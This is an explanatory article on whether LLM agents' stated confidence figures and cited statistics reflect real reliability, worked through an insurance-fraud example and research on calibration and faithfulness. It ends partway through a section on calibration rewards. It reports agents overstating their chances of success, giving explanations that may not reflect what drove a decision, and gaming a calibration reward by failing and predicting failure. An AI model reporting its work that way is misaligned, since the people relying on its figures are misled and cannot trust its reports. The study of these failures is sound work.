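# Do the confidence figures and statistics that LLM agents give for their decisions reflect real reliability?

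## What is an agent claiming when it gives a figure for its confidence?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to write text piece by piece. An LLM agent is a language model that works towards a goal in several steps and can use tools such as search, databases and code. Agents write software, answer customers and do research, and they often back a decision with a number, such as a probability of being right, a count of past cases or a percentage for how much some factor mattered. Only some of these numbers come from a calculation, and a reader usually cannot tell which from the agent's wording alone.

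In a hypothetical case, an insurer uses an agent to screen claims. The agent flags a stolen-car claim as fraud and reports that it is 85% confident because 17 of 20 similar past claims were fraudulent. It adds that the claim amount counted for 40% of the decision. The 85% is the agent's *stated confidence*. The 17 of 20 and the 40% are *numerical justifications*, which are numbers the agent offers as reasons.

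The claims handler who reads this has four separate questions to ask. *Provenance* is whether the agent obtained the figure from an actual count, with a recorded path from "17 of 20" back to actual files. *Relevance* is whether a share among those twenty claims bears on this claim. *Calibration* is whether the agent's decisions are right 85% of the time when it says 85%. *Faithfulness* is whether the count and the amount produced the decision, or something else did. A figure can be strong on any one of these and weak on another.

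### Tool calls and reasoning traces

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) defines an LLM agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any function that the surrounding software lets the model use, and a tool call is the model's request to use it. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the sequence. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and its inputs. The application runs the code and sends back the result, and the model then writes either an answer or another tool call.

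The insurance agent never opens the claims database. The model writes a request for past theft claims of a similar size, the insurer's software runs the query, and the matching files come back as text. The model then generates the text of its report. No step copies the count directly from the database into the final sentence, so the count's provenance needs a separate check.

Many models also write out intermediate steps, called the *reasoning trace*, before they answer. Users may see only part of it. OpenAI, for example, shows users only summaries of its models' reasoning, according to its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. The reasoning trace is part of a larger record, the transcript, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as everything in a run, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. (OpenAI's *Trace grading*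 calls this larger record a trace.) Tool results are better evidence of where a figure came from than the reasoning trace, because other software produced them. Even a full transcript may not show whether the agent succeeded. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by announcing that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

The same guide points out that a test of "an agent" is a test of the model together with the software that runs it. If the model or the search tool changes, the insurer therefore cannot assume that decisions given 85% confidence will be correct as often as before.

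### Provenance and relevance

If the transcript contains no search, the agent made up "17 of 20", and the 85% is at best *self-assessed confidence*, the model's judgement of its own answer, with no calculation that others could repeat. Such a figure may still be useful. If the agent's 85% flags turn out right 85% of the time, it is calibrated, even if the twenty claims are invented. Agents also give self-assessed figures without citing data. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent that put the chance of a successful software repair at 72% before any code existed, on the grounds that the issue was clear and well-defined. The insurance agent does cite data, and a false count would lead the handler to mistake a self-assessed figure for a calculated one.

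Now suppose the search was real and the agent correctly counted 17 fraudulent claims out of 20. The 85% is then *computed confidence*, the result of a procedure that someone else could repeat, though even a correct count leaves things out, such as how far twenty cases can vary by chance. Suppose further that five of the twenty past claims came with a police report and only two of those were fraudulent, while all fifteen claims without a report were fraudulent. If the new claim has a police report, the share among claims like it is 2 of 5, or 40%, so the agent's 85% is a poor guide to this claim even though it was properly computed.

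Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A single event happens once or not at all, so people usually estimate its probability by putting it into a group of "similar" cases and using the frequency in that group, as *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) describes. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) discusses a man called Smith and his chance of living to 61. Smith has many properties, and it is not clear which of them other people must share to count as similar to him. *Computing Reference Classes* (2013) gives the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's rule, which is to take the narrowest class for which adequate statistics exist. In the insurance case, narrowness and adequate statistics conflict, since claims with a police report are the narrower class but five of them are hardly enough.

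According to *Reviving Frequentism*, the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that basically every interpretation of probability faces a version of this problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) holds that it isn't a problem. The handler doesn't need to settle this disagreement, but she does need to know which features the search matched on, because that choice alone moves the figure between 40% and 85%.

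### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration concerns a long run of decisions. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions, each at a confidence of 0.8: if the confidence is calibrated, about 80 should be correct. Write $c$ for the stated confidence, and let $y$ be 1 if the decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. Calibration then means

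$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every level } p \text{ that the agent uses.}$$

The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song et al., 2021) quotes the UK Met Office to explain that an 80% forecast of rain is not wrong just because the day stays dry. Checking the forecaster's figure requires many days with an 80% forecast, to see whether it rained on about 80% of them. Similarly, finding one honest customer among the flagged claims does not show that the agent's 85% is wrong.

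Calibration affects whether the insurer blocks the right payments. Suppose that blocking an honest customer's payment costs it four times as much as paying out on a fraud. By the standard rule that Silva Filho and colleagues give, it should then block a payment only when the probability of fraud is above 4/(4+1), or 0.8. A calibrated 85% is above that threshold. But if only 60% of the payments that the agent rates at 85% are fraudulent, the insurer is blocking payments that it ought to make.

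Here are ten invented flags, with what investigators later found.

| Flagged claim | Stated confidence $c$ | Fraud found? $y$ | $(c-y)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | yes (1) | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.95 | yes (1) | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.85 | yes (1) | 0.0225 |
| 4 | 0.85 | yes (1) | 0.0225 |
| 5 | 0.85 | yes (1) | 0.0225 |
| 6 | 0.85 | no (0) | 0.7225 |
| 7 | 0.85 | no (0) | 0.7225 |
| 8 | 0.60 | yes (1) | 0.1600 |
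| 9 | 0.60 | no (0) | 0.3600 |
| 10 | 0.60 | no (0) | 0.3600 |
| Average | 0.795 | 0.60 | 0.240 |

The usual summary of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts $n$ decisions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of decisions $|B_m|$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

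With ten bins of width 0.1, each of the three confidence levels in the table falls into its own bin. At 0.95 the agent was right both times, a gap of 0.05. At 0.85 it was right three times in five, a gap of 0.25. At 0.60 it was right once in three, a gap of about 0.27. The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.267 = 0.215, but this result depends on the choice of bins. With five bins of width 0.2, the flags at 0.95 and 0.85 share a bin, so the slight underconfidence at 0.95 offsets some of the overconfidence at 0.85, and the ECE falls to 0.195 although no decision has changed.

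Ten decisions are also far too few to check whether an agent's confidence figures are accurate. An agent that is right 85% of the time when it reports 85% confidence would still get three or fewer out of five such decisions right about one time in six.

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones, regardless of its average level. A common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table has six right flags and four wrong ones, so there are 24 ways to pair a right flag with a wrong one. The right flag has higher confidence in 14 pairs and ties in 8, so the AUROC is (14 + 4)/24, or 0.75.

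Confidence figures can be calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a system that states 0.6 for every answer and is right 60% of the time. If every row of the table read 0.60, the ECE would fall to zero, but the AUROC would fall to 0.5, and the handler could not tell from the figures which flags to look at first.

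The *Brier score* responds to both properties. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

An agent gets the lowest expected score by stating the true probability. If the true chance of fraud is 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24, while stating 0.85 gives about 0.30. The agent in the table scores 0.240, and an agent that always states 0.60 gets the same score to three decimals. Silva Filho and colleagues show how to split the score into a calibration loss and a refinement loss, which remains because right and wrong decisions share the same confidence. The agent in the table has a calibration loss of 0.053 and a refinement loss of 0.187, while the constant agent has losses of 0 and 0.240. Miscalibration is the easier fault to repair. If an insurer knows from a long record that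 the agent in the table is right 60% of the time when it states 85%, the insurer can read 85% as 60%, but no such correction helps with an agent that always states 0.60.

The insurance agent's figure can be calibrated and still be a poor guide to a particular claim, because calibration is a property of the group. If three-quarters of the claims that the agent flags at 85% lack a police report, and fraud is still found in 100% of those claims and 40% of the rest, the overall share is 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 40% = 85%. The agent is calibrated, but its figure is far too high for claimants who went to the police, because only 40% of their flagged claims are fraudulent.

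It also matters whether the figure refers to one step or to the whole task, because good calibration at each step does not guarantee good calibration for the whole. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a two-step agent whose steps both depend on one toss of a fair coin. If both steps succeed only on heads, a confidence of ½ is calibrated for each, and multiplying the two gives ¼, but the whole task succeeds half the time. If one step succeeds only on heads and the other only on tails, the product is still ¼, but the task never succeeds. The fraud agent's steps also depend on each other, because if it misreads the claim form, it will search for the wrong past claims.

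### Faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. It distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Suppose the fraud agent settled on fraud when it read the claimant's address, then ran the search, found 17 of 20 and cited that. The count is real, the twenty claims are well chosen, and the flags the agent gives 85% confidence are correct 85% of the time. The explanation is still unfaithful, because the agent would have flagged the claim even if the search had returned 6 of 20. A handler who checks the count is checking something that did not affect the decision. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) cites a definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu that covers this case by distinguishing a sound argument for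 the answer from an accurate description of how the model reached it.

An explanation can also be faithful when the figure is wrong. Suppose the agent does decide by the count, but the database labels a claim "fraudulent" if anyone ever suspected it. If only 12 of the 17 were really frauds, the 85% is too high.

*LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) describes weights on factors as a way to show how much each one influenced a decision. If a rule adds up points and the amount supplies 40 of the total of 100, the 40% has an exact meaning. But suppose the agent flags claims only when the amount is large *and* the policy is new. Removing either factor removes the flag, so one could credit the amount with all of the decision or with half of it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that explanations that score parts of the input assume each part contributes independently of the others, an assumption they do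 not endorse. Without that assumption, "40%" needs a definition before anyone can call it true or false.

Faithfulness is also the hardest of the four to check, because nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on proxies instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of the process. Asking people whether an explanation seems right measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation simplifies, so some loss is unavoidable, and they recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

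### Whose decision is it?

Now suppose that a separate scoring program, a statistical model fitted to the insurer's past claims, gives this claim 0.85, and the agent only writes the explanation. The handler might read exactly the same sentences, but the 85% and its track record now belong to the scoring program, and faithfulness means that the agent's explanation matches how that program works. The agent has access only to the inputs, scores and other details that the program passes to it. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a similar arrangement, in which a separate text generator learns to explain a model's decisions from examples of written explanations. Its explanations can become very plausible, with no guarantee that they are faithful.

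This case is easier to check in one respect, because the insurer can rerun the scoring program with a smaller claim amount and, if the formula is simple, read the amount's weight directly from it. When the agent explains its own decision, there is no separate formula to inspect. The same model wrote both the decision and the explanation, but the explanation may not draw on whatever produced the decision.

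Some arrangements fall in between. Kaddour and colleagues have one agent estimate whether another agent's software repair is correct, and both agents run on the same model. The reviewing agent sees only the task and the finished repair, so its figure is an outside judgement of the repair, even though the two agents share their training.

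## How does a confidence computed from data differ from a model's own estimate?

Anyone can check a computed confidence by redoing the calculation. To check the insurance agent's 85%, an auditor needs the search the agent ran, the twenty files it returned and the rule for calling a past claim fraudulent. With those, the auditor should also get 17 of 20. If the 85% is the model's own estimate, the auditor can only ask the model again.

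An agent can report any of several computed figures as its "confidence". The table shows them for an insurer with 2,000 past theft claims on file, twenty of which match the agent's search for large claims on new policies.

| Figure | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 17/20 = 85% | Share of frauds among the twenty past claims |
| 95% Wilson interval | 64% to 95% | Range of underlying fraud rates that fit a count of 17 in 20 |
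| p-value | 0.001 | Chance of 17 or more frauds in twenty if the underlying rate were 50% |
| Support of a rule | 17/2,000 = 0.85% | Share of all past claims that fit the search and were fraudulent |
| Confidence of a rule | 17/20 = 85% | Share of the claims fitting the search that were fraudulent |
| Sampling agreement | 17/20 = 85% | Share of repeated runs in which the model gives the same verdict |

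The frequency is a fact about twenty past claims, and it becomes a forecast only on the assumption that the new claim resembles them. A *confidence interval* shows how far chance could have moved that frequency in so small a sample. For an observed share $\hat p$ among $n$ cases, the Wilson interval runs between

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

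where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p$ = 0.85 and $n$ = 20 this gives (0.946 ± 0.184)/1.192, or about 64% to 95%. (The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives 69% to 101%, which is impossible at the upper end.) With 170 frauds in 200 claims the frequency would still be 85%, but the interval would shrink to between 79% and 89%.

The "95%" means that if an analyst drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. It is not the probability that this claim is fraudulent. The formula also treats the twenty claims as independent, so if one gang filed ten of them, the real uncertainty is larger than the formula's result.

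A *p-value* is the chance of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if a given hypothesis, the null hypothesis, is true. If half of such claims were fraudulent (the null hypothesis here), about one in 800 samples of 20 would contain 17 or more frauds. An agent might wrongly report this as "99.9% confident". The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and the null hypothesis is about the rate in a group, not the individual claim being assessed.

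*Support* and *confidence* come from association rules, a data-mining method that looks for patterns such as "if the claim is large and the policy is new, then fraud". Here, "confidence" is just the frequency, meaning the share of claims fitting the rule that were fraudulent. It can be high even when the rule is useless. If 85% of all 2,000 claims were fraudulent, the rule would still have a confidence of 85%, but the handler would learn nothing new from knowing that a claim fits it.

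*Sampling agreement* uses the same arithmetic but measures something different. Suppose someone gives the model the same claim and the same files 20 times, and it returns a verdict of fraud in 17 runs. The Wilson interval is again 64% to 95%, but it now describes how often the model would return that verdict if run again, and its calculation uses no findings from fraud investigations.

### Which past claims count as similar

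Region can matter as much as a police report did. If five of the twenty past claims came from the same region as the new one and only two of those five were fraudulent, the share again falls to 40%, well outside the interval of 64% to 95%. This can happen because the interval accounts for chance within the chosen group but not for the choice of group.

In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) define this difficulty precisely. It arises when a person belongs to two groups, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome has a different frequency in each. They illustrate it with a puzzle from the philosophical literature. Of a thousand people at a rodeo, only ten paid. The crowd includes ten Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is a Canadian Scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% based on the whole crowd,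 10% based on the Scouts and 33% based on the Canadians. Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest group with adequate statistics doesn't help, because Alfred is the only Canadian Scout there.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek separates two problems. The metaphysical problem is what the probability that Alfred failed to pay actually is. Hájek answers that probability is always relative to a condition, so there is one probability given that Alfred is a Scout and another given that he is Canadian, and the two don't contradict each other. The epistemological problem is which of these probabilities should guide a decision, and Hájek concedes that this problem remains. In the insurer's case, the 85% and the 40% are both correct once each is stated with its condition, but the handler still has to choose which one to use.

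### The weight of the evidence

The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the *weight* of the argument for it. *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'* (Peden, 2018) describes weight as the quantity of relevant evidence that the argument cites. Keynes compared an urn that holds black and white balls in equal numbers with one that holds them in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but the argument about the first urn has more weight. On Keynes's account, relevant new evidence always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability.

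Keynes warned that more weight does not always mean a narrower confidence interval, although comparing 17 in 20 with 170 in 200 suggests that it does. In the insurance case, learning the region of each past claim adds relevant evidence, so the weight increases. But if the handler then relies on the five local claims, the interval is 12% to 77%, twice as wide as before. An interval can therefore be narrow only because the agent ignored a feature that matters.

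Philosophers don't agree on how to measure weight. Peden defends Henry Kyburg's proposal to measure it by how imprecise the resulting probability is, but any measure of that kind has to account for cases like the local claims. Keynes himself doubted that weight had much practical significance, and he found no principle for deciding when to stop gathering evidence. An agent that can run another search at any moment has to make that decision, and "85%" alone doesn't show how it decided.

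### Judgement inside a computed figure

The choice of cases is the largest judgement in the example, but the agent also chooses the null hypothesis. The p-value was 0.001 against a null hypothesis of 50% fraud. If the agent instead uses 70%, because the insurer already knows that most claims of this type are fraudulent, the p-value rises to 0.11 and the result no longer looks unusual.

Then there is the conversion into a single "confidence". From the same 17 of 20, an agent could report:

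- 85%, the plain frequency;
- 82%, by Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary fraud and one imaginary honest claim to guard against extreme results in small samples (18/22);
- 64%, the lower end of the Wilson interval, as a cautious figure;
- 99.9% or 89%, by subtracting one of the two p-values from 1.

Only the subtractions are errors. The other three are defensible answers to slightly different questions, but they lead to different decisions. With the earlier example's threshold of 0.8, the insurer blocks the payment at 85% or 82% and pays at 64%.

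An auditor could reproduce every one of these numbers exactly, but a computed figure still depends on judgement. The auditor can see that judgement if the agent records its choices. Agents that analyse real datasets make many more choices than this example contains. With a self-assessed figure, the auditor cannot find out which past cases influenced the model, or whether any did.

### Agreement between repeated runs

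Sampling agreement, the share of repeated runs that give the same answer, has features of both categories. It is computed, because anyone with the same model, prompt and settings can repeat the runs and get roughly the same share. But twenty runs of the same model on the same files are weaker evidence than twenty independent sources. If the database wrongly labels honest claims as fraudulent, all twenty runs can agree and be wrong.

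Agreement across runs can also be too high when the model's information is good. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should predict heads on every toss. Similarly, a model that puts the chance of fraud at 60% and has to give a verdict does best to answer "fraud" in every run. Its agreement is then 100%, although nothing is wrong with its 60% estimate. Wagner and Abend point out that training by reward pushes models towards this behaviour, because each answer is rewarded individually and the model earns the most by always giving the best one. In practice, developers limit the effect by penalising the model for moving too far from its original distribution.

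Agreement among repeated answers still helps indicate whether an answer is right. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) sampled 16 answers from a Qwen model to each of 1,500 short factual questions. Agreement separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.825, against 0.559 for the confidence the model stated when asked. On questions of this kind, a model that keeps changing its answer is probably wrong, and a reader can detect this without outside data. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to state its agreement directly, which would avoid the repeated runs.

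### Do these figures show what a model believes?

Researchers often treat stated confidence, sampling agreement and the probabilities a model assigns to its own words as measures of the model's degree of belief. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, uses all three this way. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible, though unproven, that language models have degrees of belief, which they call *credences*. They mainly argue that the three methods could fail to detect credences even if models have them.

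One objection to stated confidence is that a model produces text by random sampling. The same model might report 85% in one run and 70% in the next, so a single report depends partly on chance. Asking a hundred times and seeing where the reports cluster is itself a form of sampling agreement and has the same problems.

Agreement depends on settings that the user controls. Before choosing each token (a word or piece of a word), the model gives every candidate $k$ a score $x_k$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities using a parameter $T$, the *temperature*:

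$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Suppose the verdict is a single token, and that at $T$ = 1 "fraud" has a probability of 85% and "honest" 15%. The probability of "fraud" rises to 97% at $T$ = 0.5 and falls to 70% at $T$ = 2, although the model has not changed. Another common setting, top-p, discards all but the most likely tokens. With a cut-off of 0.8, only "fraud" would remain and agreement would be 100%. Keeling and Street accept that the natural choice is to use the temperature from training (typically 1) and discard nothing. Even then, they argue, nobody has given a mechanism that would make the frequency of an answer match the model's credence in it. Wagner and Abend's coin gives a reason to expect the two to differ often.

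The third method reads the token probabilities directly, but these are probabilities of words, whereas credences concern propositions. Suppose that, when asked whether the claim is fraudulent, a model gives "Yes" 60%, synonyms such as "Absolutely" 10%, "No" 12%, "Probably" 12% and irrelevant words the remaining 6%. Counting only "Yes" gives a credence of 60%. Adding the synonyms gives 70%. Dividing that 70% by the 82% total for all the affirmative and negative words gives 85%. Keeling and Street reject all three rules. The last fails because it ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine the 12% chance of that word with the doubt it conveys. They add that rewording a question can change the probabilities while leaving the proposition the same.

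Later experiments largely support their doubts about token probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each question and answer fixed and changed only the text around them, across five open models and four sets of questions. The average token probability of the answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The ranking of the answers also changed, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed whether the token probability or the model's stated confidence was better calibrated. The two prompts asked for different things, so this is a harsher test than a rewording, but a measure of belief in the answer should not have changed nearly that much.

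The evidence is less clear for sampling agreement. Matta and colleagues explicitly assume that the frequency of an answer equals the model's credence in it, an assumption Keeling and Street judged inadequate. They test whether agreement at least behaves like a coherent set of beliefs. They used two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Naming the director makes the question easier, so a coherent believer cannot be less confident about that version. But agreement was lower on the easier version in 31% of cases.

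The 31% figure does not establish incoherence on its own, because with 16 samples per question, chance alone can reverse the order. If a model's true rate of agreement were 85% on both versions, the easier one would come out lower about 40% of the time. Matta and colleagues describe the drops as often substantial, which suggests that noise does not explain all of them. But they sampled at a temperature of 0.5, whereas Keeling and Street regard a temperature of 1 as undistorted. Matta and colleagues also note that a violation could mean either that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that agreement fails to measure them.

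Stated confidence did worse than Keeling and Street's argument about luck would suggest. When the Qwen model gave several conflicting answers to the same question, at most one could be right, so its confidence in them should have added up to no more than 1. But the model rated nearly every answer as almost certain, so the total differed from 1 by about 5 on average, and asking more often would not fix that.

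The figures can still be useful to the claims handler. Keeling and Street grant that an engineer who only wants calibrated probabilities need not care whether they reflect a degree of belief in the model.

### When there are no relevant cases

Suppose the insurer starts to cover electric cargo bikes, and the first theft claim arrives. A search finds no past cases from which to compute a fraud rate. The agent could count car thefts instead, but the figure would depend almost entirely on the judgement that bikes are like cars. Asking the model for its own estimate may be better, because its training text contains a great deal about theft, fraud and bicycles, and its estimate can reflect details that no count covers, such as a purchase receipt dated after the theft.

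The same holds when data exist but omit the decisive fact. If a photograph shows the car in the claimant's garage a week after the reported theft, the 17 of 20 figure is irrelevant, and a sensible estimate should differ from it.

Wagner and Abend argue on theoretical grounds for self-assessment in such cases. Asking a model for a probability means asking about the event itself, whereas token probabilities and repeated verdicts measure how likely the model is to give a particular answer. In the coin example, a well-informed model can answer "60%" every time and be right. Their argument shows that a stated probability is the right kind of quantity, but not that models state it accurately.

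The insurer can test accuracy once claims accumulate. Roth and Tolbert show that the reference class problem eases when a system makes many predictions, though it remains for any single one. Suppose that on 200 claims the count of similar cases gives about an 85% chance of fraud, while the model's own estimate is about 40%. Those 200 claims form a reference class of their own, and the insurer can find out how many were fraudulent. If 170 were, the model's estimates were wrong on this group, and if 80 were, the counts were wrong. If 120 were, both were wrong and the insurer can correct both. A self-assessed figure can acquire a track record this way, but the insurer has to decide the first cargo-bike claim before that record exists.

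## How accurate are agents' own estimates of success?

LLM agents usually overestimate their chances of success, often by 30 percentage points or more. Their estimates can still be useful for ranking tasks, because in some settings agents give higher estimates to the tasks they go on to complete. An insurer might use such estimates to decide which claims a person should review first, but it could not safely rely on a fixed cutoff such as 0.8.

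Early work, from 2022 and 2023, tested models on single questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Models trained to predict which questions they could answer were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) reported that GPT-3, after training to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems, stayed moderately calibrated on types of problem outside the training set. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the stated confidence of chat models trained on human feedback was usually better calibrated than the agreement among ten repeated answers, often with about half the error. But *Can LLMs Express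 Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that stated figures mostly fell between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five, while accuracy was much lower.

Some newer models are well calibrated on single questions. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 both had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.07, although a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had 0.34. An agent's estimate is harder to get right because it has to cover a series of actions, some of which may not have happened yet.

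### Before, during and after a software repair

Kaddour and colleagues had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs that change 107 lines across four files on average. A second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success on each task before, during and after the work. Beforehand, it could read the task and the code but could not run anything. During the work, it saw the first agent's progress after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished repair. The researchers then used one prompt to ask whether the repair was correct and another to tell the agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

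| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

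Gemini succeeded on 22% of the tasks, but its average estimate of success was 99% before the work and 77% afterward. With an average of 99%, the earlier estimates could hardly distinguish harder tasks from easier ones. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful repairs were below 30%.

In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini each overestimated the success of both their own repairs and the other's, so favouritism towards a model's own work does not explain the overconfidence. GPT rated its own repairs 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own.

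Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than those made after it, even though the later ones drew on more information. The AUROC was only 0.02 to 0.09 higher beforehand across the three models, and none of the differences is statistically significant. For Claude, the 95% interval was 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. If timing made no difference, all three models would still have a higher AUROC beforehand about one time in eight, and probably more often, since they worked on the same tasks.

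Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair can distract the reviewing agent from how hard the task is. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the repair depended on the exact name of a browser setting, which it could not look up. The reviewing agent saw a tidy repair and estimated 82%, but the repair failed.

Agents' estimates usually fell during the work, whether the task succeeded or failed. Claude's average dropped from 58% at the first check to 17% at the last, which is below its actual success rate. The drop was slightly larger on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points), so a company that stopped Claude whenever its confidence fell would have stopped many runs that would have succeeded. Gemini's estimates were better at separating successes from failures, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as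 the work went on.

Telling the agent to look for bugs reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at about twice the cost. For GPT, however, the instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount for successful repairs (11 points) as for failed ones (12 points), and a uniform cut makes any overconfident agent look better calibrated. Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits a curve from stated confidence to actual success, reduced GPT's ECE to 0.01 without the instruction to look for bugs. But GPT's original estimates barely separated successes from failures, so the corrected estimates must be close to 35% for nearly every task.

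For the other two models, looking for bugs may have added information about whether a repair had worked. It lowered Claude's estimates by 16 points for failed repairs and 8 points for successful ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5 points. With 100 tasks, the difference between the drops for failed and successful repairs is not statistically significant for either model.

Comparing several models' estimates is not a reliable check either. Before starting, all three models made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, counting estimates above 50% as predictions of success. Only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

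### Web search and code execution

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a tool's effect on confidence differs between web search, which supplies evidence, and code execution, which can check a calculation. They ran Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, without tools, with instructions to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning that rewarded successful tool use. They then averaged the model's stated confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

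| Question set | Tool | Without tool | Instructed to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | code | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Agents' confidence in wrong answers rose when they used search and fell when they used code. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, even if it doesn't answer the question. The insurance agent's search for similar claims has the same weakness.

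These averages cover only wrong answers, so they do not show that search makes calibration worse overall. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 15.5% without tools to 43.1% after training, so some of the extra confidence was justified. The model also used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject. Even with code, the trained agent was poorly calibrated on AIME 2024, where it was right 18% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.69.

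### Training an agent to state its chances

Xuan and colleagues also trained search agents with a reward for calibration. A simple reward of this kind gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between confidence and outcome. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0 therefore earns the same as a right answer with a confidence of 0, and an agent can avoid any penalty by failing and predicting that it will fail. With this reward, the 3B model's ECE on Natural Questions fell to 0.09, but its accuracy also fell to 22.3%, about half its accuracy with ordinary training.

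Their own reward keeps right and wrong answers apart. For a stated confidence $q$ and positive weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, it is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\left(1-(1-q)^2\right) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2 q^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

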